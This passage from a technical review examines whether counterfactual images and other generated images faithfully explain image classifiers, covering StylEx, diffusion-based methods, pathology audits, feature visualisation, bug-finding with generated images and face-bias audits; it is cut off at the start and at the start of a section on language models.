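Even the 0.20 fall is the edit's effect on the reconstruction, and its effect on the original X-ray may differ. Classifiers usually add up evidence and then convert the total into a probability, so the same evidence moves a probability of 0.60 further than one of 0.90. The edit divides the reconstruction's odds of being abnormal by 2.25, from 1.5 to 0.67. If it did the same to the original X-ray, the odds would fall from 9 to 4, which is a probability of 0.80. The smaller heart would then lower the probability by only 0.10, and the classifier would still call the X-ray abnormal.

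One remedy is to subtract the unedited reconstruction from the edited one and add the difference to the original X-ray, much as the photo editor of Zhu and colleagues transferred its edits to the photograph. This keeps any grain that the generator lost, but the result may show ghost edges if the generator drew the heart in a slightly different place.

A high similarity score for the reconstruction can't replace running the classifier on it. In one test, Augustin and colleagues used an ordinary ImageNet classifier to steer a picture of a ladybird towards "weevil". The classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 0.99, although the picture had hardly changed. Reconstruction errors will usually do less harm, because they aren't chosen for their effect on the classifier as these changes were. But the example shows that two images can look the same to a person and be classified differently.

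### How StylEx trains a generator for one classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which makes agreement between the image and its reconstruction part of the generator's training. It trains an encoder E, a StyleGAN2 generator G and a discriminator together, while the classifier C stays fixed. The encoder turns a photograph x into a code w. The program appends the classifier's output C(x) to this code, and the generator produces the reconstruction

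x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

The training loss is a sum of four terms:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The first is the usual GAN loss, which rewards realistic images, and the second is StyleGAN2's penalty for uneven responses to changes in w. The reconstruction term combines the pixel difference between x and x′, their LPIPS distance, and the difference between their codes, ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖. The last term is specific to StylEx:

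L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)) = Σ Cₖ(x′) · log(Cₖ(x′) / Cₖ(x))

The sum runs over the classes k. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the classifier gives both images the same probabilities and grows the more those probabilities differ. For the invented X-ray, where the classifier gives a probability of 0.90 for the original and 0.60 for the reconstruction, it is 0.31.

Training therefore pushes the generator towards satisfying premise 4. This may not succeed for every image, and the paper's results don't include a measurement of how closely the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction agree after training. Equal outputs could also have different causes. For example, the classifier might call an X-ray abnormal because of a faint shadow on the lung, and call the reconstruction equally abnormal because the generator drew the heart too large. The loss would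 then be zero, but the reconstruction would give a false explanation.

### Finding the attributes

Each layer of StyleGAN2 converts w into a list of numbers that scale the layer's channels. Together, these numbers form StyleSpace, where a single coordinate often controls a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils. StylEx looks for coordinates that affect the classifier with a procedure called AttFind. It starts with a target class y and a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes:

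1. For every image and every coordinate, raise and lower the coordinate, generate the two images and record how the classifier's score for y changes.
2. Average the changes over the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images whose score rose by more than a threshold, and repeat with the rest until no images remain or there are enough coordinates.

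To explain the classifier's decision on one photograph, the program can show the coordinates that individually affect that decision most. It can also add changes one at a time, always choosing the most effective, until the decision flips.

The published algorithm subtracts the score of the original image, not that of the reconstruction. For any one image, the reconstruction error adds the same amount to every coordinate's effect, so it doesn't change their order, but it can affect the other steps. Suppose reconstruction alone raises the average score for y by 0.3, and a coordinate raises it by 0.2 in one direction and lowers it by 0.2 in the other. The recorded changes are then 0.5 and 0.1. Both are positive, so the algorithm discards the coordinate even though it works. Subtracting C(x′) instead would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

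### Results on animals, faces, leaves and retinas

The StylEx team tested the method on classifiers of cats and dogs, wild cats, birds, faces, plant leaves and retinal photographs. For six of them, they took 1,000 random images and counted how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the decision. They compared StylEx with a version whose generator had trained without the classifier, and with an earlier way of choosing coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2, based on how much their values differ between classes:

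| Decisions flipped with up to ten attributes | StylEx | StylEx without the classifier in training | Earlier selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, with or without macular edema | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves, healthy or sick | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

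Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten attributes rarely sufficed, but 40 flipped 94% of the decisions.

The retinal images show most clearly why the generator matters. Diabetic macular edema is a swelling at the centre of the retina, and its signs in a photograph are small. A generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas, an extreme case of mode dropping. Changing its code could not add or remove signs of disease, so it could not show which signs the classifier used. Training with the classifier raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

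The zero also suggests that the team compared each edited image with its reconstruction, which is the right comparison. A random selection of 1,000 retinas presumably included diseased ones, and each of those became "healthy" as soon as the generator reconstructed it. If the team had compared the edited images with the originals, these would have counted as flips even without an edit.

Two user studies tested whether people could recognise the attributes. In the first, participants watched two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so chance was 50%. They were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs and 92% for leaves. With the earlier selection method, they were right 78%, 85%, 65% and 91% of the time, respectively. In the second study, participants described each change in one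 to four words. For the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age, everyone used the word "glasses". All but one of the StylEx attributes had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of the attributes from the earlier method.

### Attributes that real images may lack

A generator trained to match a classifier's outputs could learn to produce evidence that never occurs in photographs. The classifier loss depends only on how close the classifier's output on the generated image is to C(x), its output on the original. Because the generator also receives C(x), it could lower this loss without using any signs of disease in the image. When C(x) is high, it could add a faint texture that happens to raise the classifier's output for edema. Strengthening this texture would reliably change the classifier's output and reveal a real weakness of the classifier,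 but it would not explain the decision on a patient's photograph, which never contained the texture.

Part of the paper's reply is that StylEx aims to explain what the classifier has learned, whether or not that is medically correct. This doesn't remove the problem, since a researcher who asks about one photograph wants to know what the classifier used in that photograph. The training helps more, because the discriminator penalises textures that don't occur in real images and the reconstruction loss penalises additions to the particular image being reconstructed. The attributes that StylEx found for leaves and retinas also matched known signs of disease.

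On faces, a generator trained without access to the classifier flipped almost as many decisions as StylEx did. That generator could not have learned to exploit the classifier, so the success on faces doesn't depend on learning to do so. This argument doesn't apply to retinas, where the whole effect depends on training with the classifier.

The user studies don't establish that these attributes explain the classifier's decisions on real photographs, because people can recognise and name an attribute that no photograph contains. If StylEx shows that paler eyelids raise a classifier's output, a researcher could test this directly by measuring how pale the eyelids are in a few hundred unedited photographs and checking whether the output rises with paleness. Other features that vary with eyelid paleness, such as age, could also produce this relationship, but finding no relationship would count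 against the explanation.

### Medical specialists review the attributes

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. They showed the resulting attributes to a panel that included an ophthalmologist, a chest radiologist, engineers and social scientists. Several attributes were signs that doctors already use, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. These served as a check that the method could recover what a good classifier should have learned.

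Other attributes had nothing to do with disease. Thicker eyeliner raised the classifier's output for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, and also raised a second output that predicted whether the patient was female. The panel suggested that the classifier had picked up an indirect association, because women are more likely than men to have low haemoglobin and to wear eyeliner. Eyeliner does occur in photographs, so the general worry about invented evidence hardly applies here. Darker chest X-rays raised the output for "abnormal", possibly because hospitals X-ray very sick patients in bed with portable machines, whose images vary more in exposure.

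The panel's agreement with the method is less impressive because one expert in each field had first selected attributes for being clear and physiologically plausible. Lang and colleagues also report attributes that the specialists could not interpret.

Their filtering steps show that edits can leave the region where the generator works properly. The program moved each coordinate by four standard deviations, a distance that a normally distributed value exceeds about once in 16,000 draws. The researchers first excluded 2,048 of the 5,952 coordinates because they tended to make coarse, often unrealistic changes. They then removed coordinates with inconsistent effects on the two classes, an inconsistency they associated with unusual images and unreliable classifier outputs. This second filter can't detect an unrealistic edit that affects the classifier consistently.

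Lang and colleagues present the method as a way to study classifiers and datasets, and warn that it may not consistently explain a classifier's output for a particular image. The warning is sensible because an average over 1,000 images can show that a classifier responds to eyeliner, but one patient's result may depend on something else that the reconstruction lost.

### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

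StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, and it works best on images with a standard layout. Methods based on diffusion models can avoid both restrictions. These methods add noise to the photograph and use the classifier to guide the denoising towards another class, so the same diffusion model can serve many classifiers. However, an ordinary classifier is trained on clean images, so its guidance on noisy ones is unreliable.

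DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022, *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*) solves this by denoising the image completely before every use of the classifier. It adds noise up to step 60 of 200, then removes it step by step. At each step, it generates a clean image, computes how that image should change to reach the target class, and uses that change to steer the noisy image. One explanation takes 60 + 59 + 58 + … runs of the denoising network, or about 1,800.

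Three things limit changes to the rest of the photograph. Stopping at step 60 leaves its coarse structure visible in the noise, a perceptual loss penalises differences in how the images look, and a small pixel loss penalises the remaining differences. In tests with a smile classifier on celebrity faces, a face-recognition network matched 98.3% of the results to the original person. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes of pendants and hands changed slightly.

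They also ran a version with no guidance at all, which shows how much the noising and denoising change the decision by themselves:

| Version | Decisions flipped | Average probability of the new class, when flipped | Pixel difference, when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.6% | 0.735 | 0.0492 |
| DiME | 97.9% | 0.924 | 0.0430 |

The unguided run is the control that the invented X-ray example calls for. Its result is mostly reassuring, because guidance clearly causes most of the flips. But if the same faces also flipped with guidance, about 9% of DiME's successes would have happened without it, and the changes to those faces' smiles would not explain the classifier's decisions. The classifier gave the new class an average probability of 0.735 for the faces that flipped without guidance, so they were not all close decisions.

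The control isn't exact. Turning off guidance also removes the losses that keep the image close to the original, so the program may alter the face more than DiME does. Because the noise is random, a face could flip in one run and not in the next. The count also leaves out changes too small to flip a decision, such as a fall in the classifier's output from 0.90 to 0.60. A better control would keep the perceptual and pixel losses, remove only the classifier's guidance, use the same random noise as the guided run, and report the classifier's output for each photograph.

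### Borrowing a second classifier

Augustin and colleagues wanted a method that works for any ImageNet classifier. Their program, DVCE, starts from the halfway point of the noise schedule. At each step it estimates the clean image directly from the predicted noise, which is much cheaper than denoising completely. It then combines two directions, each scaled to length 1:

0.1 · (towards the target class) − 0.15 · (away from the original)

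The second direction comes from the sum of the absolute pixel differences, which favours a few larger changes over many small ones. The diffusion model has no information about classes, so in principle all the features of the new class come from the classifier under study.

An ordinary classifier's guidance produced almost invisible changes, as with the ladybird. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose guidance produces visible features. If the two classifiers' directions differ by more than 30 degrees, the program tilts the first classifier's direction 30 degrees towards the second's. A step of length 1 then moves 0.87 along the first classifier's direction and 0.50 at right angles to it.

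This step still raises the output of the classifier under study, so that classifier does assign the final image to the new class. But its own direction had produced hardly any visible change, so much of what a person sees may come from the 0.50 that the second classifier supplies. If the picture gains a weevil's snout, the second classifier may respond to the snout while the first responds mainly to a faint texture. Pasting only the snout into the original photograph and running the first classifier on the result would test this.

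For their comparison with other methods, Augustin and colleagues used a robust classifier that needs no such help. Twenty participants judged 62.0% of DVCE's changes meaningful, against 48.4% and 38.7% for two earlier methods, but judged only 34.7% of its images realistic. The comparison includes the classifier's average confidence in the target class, 0.932, but no output for images put through the same noising and denoising without guidance, so it doesn't show how much of the change in output comes from the diffusion model. Such omissions may be easy to overlook, since evaluation methods in the field vary widely and often amount to inspecting a few examples, according to *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023).

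Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) adapted DVCE to retinal images in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They asked ophthalmologists and AI researchers to pick out the generated image from a group. The participants could not distinguish counterfactual photographs of the retina from real ones, but they identified generated optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section, more often than chance. The photographs also contained clinically meaningful signs of disease. These results support using the photographs to teach students or inform patients, as the researchers intend. They are weaker evidence that the photographs explain the classifier's decision, because even a perfectly realistic reconstruction can change the classifier's output.

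### Changing only part of the image

Leaving most of the photograph unchanged also limits reconstruction errors. The method in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) allows changes only inside a region chosen in advance, so any change in the classifier's output must come from that region. The paper concludes that a user can infer causes from such explanations. They do show where the cause lies, but the generator still redraws the region. If it replaces a dog's head with a cat's, it may also lose the texture of the fur. To tell which change mattered, the user would need an unguided redrawing of the same region as a control.

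The choice of region also limits what the explanation can reveal. If a chest X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's mark in the corner, changes inside the lungs will not show it. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) choose the region with algorithms that estimate which parts of the image influenced the classifier. Their method also works on ordinary classifiers without a second, robust one, which removes the ambiguity about the weevil's snout. But it uses a latent diffusion model, so the image can lose detail in compression as well as in denoising.

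*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts any image that changes the classification as a counterfactual, and still judges its quality mainly by its similarity to the original. This criterion rules out large irrelevant changes, but the ladybird example shows that a very close image can still be a poor explanation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that users should ideally be able to inspect which concepts led to the decision. StylEx comes closer to this than DiME or DVCE because it can change one attribute at a time. *CounterFlow* (2026) extends counterfactual images to flow models, but its experiments cover only handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so it is too early to know how well it works on medical images.

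### Pathologists and cancer classifiers

The most thorough recent medical test comes from Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Their system, MoPaDi, explains classifiers of cancer tissue. Its encoder summarises a small square of a microscope slide in 512 numbers, z, and DDIM inversion produces a noise map x_T that holds the remaining detail. To make a counterfactual, the program moves z in the direction d that favours the target class and leaves the noise map unchanged:

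x_cf = D(x_T, z + 512 · α · d)

Here D is the diffusion model and α sets the strength of the edit. The classifiers take the encoder's 512 numbers as input, so MoPaDi can explain only classifiers built on its own encoder.

The main test concerned microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colorectal cancers. Žigutytė and colleagues measured how much the classifier's raw score changed from the original image to the counterfactual, so their measure includes any effect of reconstruction. They judged the reconstructions separately, by their similarity to the originals. For colorectal tissue, the features that another pathology network extracted from the original and the reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. Reconstruction therefore changes features that a network can detect, but the similarity doesn't show how much it changes the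 classifier's score.

Their other results allow a rough estimate. Edits towards high instability raised the score by a median of 8.9, and edits in the opposite direction lowered it by 7.6. If the two edits were equally strong, and reconstruction added the same amount r to both, then

r = (8.9 − 7.6) / 2 = 0.65

This is small compared with the edits' effect of about 8.25, but it is only an estimate for a typical patient, and individual images could shift by much more in either direction. As the edit strength α increased, more images crossed into the target class, and the outputs of three independent classifiers also moved further in the intended direction. The reconstruction is the same at every strength, so it can't explain the increase.

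Three pathologists then examined 52 sequences that ran from an original image to its counterfactual, and marked which checklist features they saw at each end. In edits towards high instability, the glands lost their structure, solid growth became more prominent and mucus increased, all known signs of the condition. In a separate blind test on several cancers, four raters mistook 41.7% of the generated images for real ones. Žigutytė and colleagues treat the instability result mainly as an audit of the classifier, which was only moderately accurate.

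The lung cancer results may be more informative, because the pathologists and the classifier partly disagreed. Some images that the classifier now assigned to adenocarcinoma still had clear features of squamous cell carcinoma, the original type. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may prioritize other features. Alternatively, the generator might have left in features that the classifier uses but changed others enough to outweigh them. Removing the remaining squamous features with a further edit and running the classifier again would help distinguish these possibilities.

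The pathologists knew which end of each sequence was the original, and the counterfactual at the other end contained both the edit and any reconstruction error. If the generator had blurred the nuclei while redrawing the tissue, the pathologists could have recorded the blur as part of the explanation. A study could measure how often pathologists report changes that the edit did not make by including some sequences that end in an unedited reconstruction, without telling them which ones.

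## Testing and visualising classifiers with synthetic images

Counterfactual images start from a photograph whose classification someone wants to explain, but researchers also study classifiers with synthetic images that don't correspond to any photograph. They may synthesise an image that strongly activates one part of the network, or generate thousands of test images from text prompts and look for classification errors. No photograph has to pass through a generator, so these methods don't depend on premises 1 to 3. They do depend on a broader version of premise 4, that the classifier treats photographs as it treats the synthetic images. Repeating the measurement on photographs would show whether the finding holds for them too, but many studies don't do this.

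### Synthesising an image that excites a unit

Feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit in a classifier responds to. The program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation a(x), alters the image slightly and repeats. It is looking for

x* = argmax over x of a(x)

Without further constraints, the search tends to produce "fooling" images, which activate the unit but don't resemble anything it learned to detect. Hand-designed penalties help, for example one on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

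Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, constrained the search with a generator instead. Their program leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the generator's code y:

y* = argmax over y of [a(G(y)) − 0.005 · ‖y‖]

This resembles inversion by gradient descent, except that the goal is a high activation instead of a match to a photograph. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's activations. The program keeps each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs.

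The resulting images look far more realistic but aren't necessarily more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, and they chose their settings for image quality. The generator also limits what a visualisation can show. It produced poor images of human and animal faces, so a unit that responds to faces could seem to respond to something vaguer.

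The main argument for synthetic images is that they can separate possible causes of a unit's response that appear together in photographs. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the unit might be responding to the mower, the grass or both. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesised for the lawn mower unit also contains grass, the unit has probably learned to use the grass.

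A generator weakens this argument because it learned from photographs in which mowers and grass appear together. Suppose one number in the code, z, controls both, giving a mower of strength z and grass of strength 0.8z. Searching for an image that activates a mower unit will then raise z and fill the image with grass, even if the unit ignores grass. Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that the overall structure of their images doesn't come from the generator, but a background detail still could. Photographs of mowers on concrete would directly test whether the unit depends on grass.

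### What people learn from the images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether visualisations help people predict how a unit responds to photographs. The study used Inception V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and a popular visualisation method from 2017 that relies on hand-designed constraints. Ten participants saw reference images that excited a unit very strongly or very weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would excite it strongly.

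Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, and they gave correct answers almost four seconds faster on average with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%, respectively. Experts did no better than laypeople.

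People can therefore apply what they learn from synthetic images to photographs, although they learn more from example photographs. The task may favour photographs, because the references and the correct answers both come from the photographs that excite the unit most. A participant could match one lawn mower on grass with another without knowing whether the mower or the grass excited the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly need explanations of how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but it doesn't address the argument about separating causes.

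Several of the same researchers then tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a unit to respond. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of photographs that strongly excited a unit, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One version covered the area where the square reduced the activation most, and the other covered the area where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the version that still excited the unit more. If synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's response, people who have seen them should know which part needs to stay visible.

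The 323 crowd workers in the experiment were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic ones. Accuracy was also 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important region. A simple rule that ignores the unit, choosing the version whose square hides the more uniform area, scored 63%.

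This is evidence against the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do, because the task should have shown any such advantage. It isn't decisive, because a large square can't separate a mower's wheels from the grass around them, and no type of reference helped much. Both studies also used only one classifier and one visualisation method, so they don't show whether images made with a generator would help more.

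### Whether the network processes visualisations like photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) visualised the units in the last layer of Inception V1, each of which stands for one class. At every layer, they measured how closely the network's activations for a class's visualisation matched those for photographs of that class. They scaled the score so that two photographs of the same class would typically score 1, and two of different classes 0.

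The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, photographs of cats had about as little in common with the visualisation of "cat" as with photographs of pizza. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have unusual colours or textures, which would affect the early layers, but the mismatch continued well into the middle of the network. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

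This is compatible with the 82% accuracy in the earlier experiment. A visualisation can give people a rough idea of what excites a unit even if the network processes the visualisation differently from real images. The comparison of activations also covered only last-layer units, while Borowski and colleagues tested units throughout the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations display arbitrary pictures while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. They prove that better optimisation can't guarantee a reliable visualisation. Suppose a perfect method finds the two images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations, along with both values. Someone who otherwise knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network must still guess its activation on a new image. The guess with the smallest guaranteed error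 is the midpoint of the two values, which may be wrong by half the range.

The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ illustrate the problem. Both increase throughout from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so their "visualisations" are identical, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.999.

This is a worst-case result, and trained units may be much more regular. It also applies to someone who has seen only the photographs that excite a unit most and least. It is still a reason for caution about the human experiments, because Borowski and colleagues took their test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, and most photographs fall in between.

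### Searching for errors with generated images

A classifier that is accurate on average may still fail regularly in particular circumstances, such as when a fly sits on a flower. Ordinary test sets may contain few photographs of any one circumstance, but a text-to-image model can generate as many as a researcher wants. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automated the search:

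1. Generate images of a class from a plain prompt and record how often the classifier gets them wrong.
2. Use a captioning model to describe the misclassified images.
3. Generate new images from each description and check whether the error becomes more common.
4. Shorten the description to find the detail that matters.

They applied this to ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and then looked for the same errors in photographs from Google Image Search. For two errors they used 30 photographs per query. For 36 others they downloaded the first 100 results per prompt and averaged over five networks. The table gives a selection, with the rate for the plain prompt first and the rate with the added detail second:

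| Error | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower, called a bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 0 of 30 → 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish in a net, called a chain-link fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 0 of 30 → 4 of 30 |
| Flying robin, called a hummingbird | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| Lighthouse on a small island, called a submarine | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter with a flame, called a candle | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |
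| White envelope with a red dot, called a ping-pong ball | 1.04% → 75% | 0% → 0% |

Six of the 36 errors also occurred on photographs, and the added detail made all six more common. The classifiers never made the other 30 errors on a photograph, with or without the detail.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal these errors. That is plausible for rare errors, since an error that occurs on 1% of photographs would be absent from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time. But it can't explain the envelope result, because an error rate near 75% on photographs should have produced dozens of errors. Either the search returned few white envelopes with a red dot, or the error depends on how the generator renders them. Looking through the downloaded photographs would help distinguish these explanations.

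The evidence for the fly is also weak. If the flower made no difference, both errors would fall among the flower photographs about 25% of the time. If the nets made no difference for the crayfish, all four errors would fall among the photographs with nets about 6% of the time.

Error rates on generated images are also a poor guide to rates on photographs. With plain prompts, the classifier misclassified 0.11% of generated Persian cats, 0.48% of flies and 0.93% of crayfish. On ImageNet photographs of the same animals, the rates were 16%, 8% and 18%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator draws more typical examples. It also has peculiarities, such as making about 9% of its crayfish blue, a colour found in an estimated 1 in 10,000 real ones.

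### When photographs change the conclusion

An error found on synthetic images can recur on photographs, but the difference between classifiers may not stay the same. *PromptAttack*, the method in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), is designed to cover unusual combinations of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. One of the worst combinations for minivans was the rear view of a small orange one in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older classifier, misclassified 25% of these generated images as snowploughs, compared with 1% for the newer ConvNeXt-B.

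The researchers then selected 16 matching photographs from the web collection LAION-5B. VGG16 classified 8 of them as snowploughs, and ConvNeXt-B classified 6 as snowploughs. The error therefore also occurs on these photographs, but the newer classifier's apparent advantage almost disappears. Sixteen photographs are too few to estimate the error rates precisely, though six errors would be extremely unlikely if ConvNeXt-B's true rate were 1%.

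Generated images can also point to the wrong cause. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for photographs of plates in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. Almost all of the generated plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the failures that seemed to be due to the grass may have been due to the missing food.

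To make the generated plates more like those in ImageNet, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion. This method learns a vector v that acts as a new word in the prompt, while the generator stays fixed:

v* = argmin over v of E[‖ε − ε(xₜ, t, v)‖²]

Here xₜ is a photograph of a plate with added noise ε, and ε(xₜ, t, v) is the network's prediction of that noise. The vector captures what the photographs have in common, so it describes a class and can't reproduce any particular photograph. With the new word, the classifier's accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates, 75% on plates in the grass and 6% on empty plates.

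The researchers then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They present the classifier's answers as confirmation that the problem was the empty plate, but they show individual examples and give no error rate. Grass had also seemed to make the classifier fail badly, but that effect had already disappeared in tests with better-matched generated images.

Vendrow and colleagues also built a benchmark of generated images covering 23 changes, including weather, lighting and artistic style. Classifiers' gains on ordinary images carried over less to unusual lighting than to unusual backgrounds. This pattern still needs to be tested on photographs, because the plates show how easily an unnoticed difference can produce a misleading result.

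### Using generated images to find real ones

A generated image can also serve as a search query, so that the final evidence consists of real images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, used this approach to study models that answer questions about images. They looked for images in which a model reports an object that isn't there. Their program adjusts the input C of a one-step diffusion model to minimise

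−log p(yes | G(C)) − log(1 − d(G(C)))

Here p is the probability that the model under study answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and d is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term rewards images that mislead the model, and the second prevents the program from drawing the object.

The program then searches a web collection for real images similar to the generated one, and keeps those for which the model outputs "yes" and the detector finds nothing. It searches again for images similar to each of these to check that the error isn't isolated. Across 380 kinds of object, this found 221,700 images that produced the error in a model called PaliGemma. Searching with text queries that a language model wrote without using PaliGemma's answers found 99,300. People checked ten images per object from the larger set and found that 5.2% contained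 the object and another 7.8% were unclear.

Some of the errors would have been hard to guess. For example, PaliGemma detected leopards in pictures of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist. The errors occur on real images, so they don't depend on how realistic the generated queries are. But the program selected these images because they caused errors, so their number isn't an error rate. The results also omit the share of generated failures that recurred on similar real images.

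*ImageNet-D* (2024) tests classifiers directly on generated images. It combines objects with varied backgrounds, textures and materials, and selects images that several classifiers get wrong. People check that each image is valid before it is used to test other classifiers. An error that recurs in other classifiers isn't peculiar to one network, but the classifiers might all be reacting to the same oddity in generated images. Testing them on photographs of the same combinations would help rule this out.

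### Auditing classifiers with generated faces

In collections of photographs, attributes such as age, hairstyle and lighting vary together, so it is hard to tell why a face classifier works better for some groups than for others. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 20% of faces with glasses and 2% of faces without, whatever the person's age. If 60% of older people and 20% of younger people wear glasses, the error rate will be 12.8% for older people and 5.6% for younger people. Age will seem to affect the error rate, although the difference comes entirely from glasses. Generated faces that differ only in age would show no gap.

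Both results are useful. Older people who use the system encounter more errors, and an audit with matched faces would hide this. An engineer who wants to correct the classifier needs to know about the glasses.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated sets of faces that differed in attributes such as gender and skin tone but were matched on others. Their audit of gender classifiers with these faces showed a different pattern of bias from an audit with photographs. This doesn't show which audit is right about the cause of the bias, because other attributes may have varied with skin tone in the photographs, or the generator may have changed something else along with skin tone.

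Generators have correlations of this kind. In the InterFaceGAN experiments, making a face older also tended to make it male. If the ageing edit in the invented example adds glasses to 30% of faces that had none, the error rate rises from 2% to 7.4%, and an auditor would wrongly attribute the increase to age. People who label the finished images can notice the added glasses, but they may miss changes in skin texture or sharpness that they weren't asked to look for.

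Human labels are also essential in audits of face verification, where a program decides whether two images show the same person. Generated faces have no real identities to check against, so *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) relies on people to judge whether two faces match. Three academic verification models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on Caucasian ones. The labels could affect this result if the annotators found some groups harder to tell apart. Repeating the comparison on photographs of people whose identities are known would avoid that problem.

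In tests with *PromptAttack*, one classifier assigned up to 25% of the generated images for some descriptions, such as "old male African" with long hair, to the category "ape". The researchers compared only the scores for "ape" and the human category and ignored thousands of others, so the full classifier might have labelled the images differently. The main results include a check on real photographs for minivans but not for people. A Google photo app made a similar racist error on real photographs in 2015, which makes the finding plausible but doesn't confirm it for this classifier. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* also warns that if a generator can't draw people from some marginalised group, an audit that relies on it can't find errors that affect that group.

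An audit of a program that detects generated faces only partly needs to extend its findings to photographs. Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, tested five such detectors on generated faces with 25 controlled attributes, and found that they were generally biased by the presence or absence of particular attributes. Generated faces can show which fakes a detector misses, provided they resemble the fakes that people encounter. But a detector can also label a genuine photograph as fake, and only photographs can show whether it does so more often for some people than for others.

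## Language models: model-written and human-written text

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It accepts any text as input, so a researcher can run it on human-written text as easily as on its own output and record the activations at every token. Premise 1 holds trivially because there is no code to recover, and premise 3 holds as long as the researcher doesn't alter the network.

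A language model's activations depend on its weights and the text so far, not on who wrote the text. A model that reads back its own paragraph after the same prompt therefore computes what it computed while writing it, apart from rounding. But people write differently from models. They make typing errors, change the subject and choose words that a model rarely would. A finding made on one kind of text may not hold for the other, so Premise 2 is still in doubt.

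The closest counterpart to a latent code is the randomness used in sampling. At each step, a program can draw a random number g from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, for every possible token w, and pick the token with the largest value of

log p(w) + g(w)

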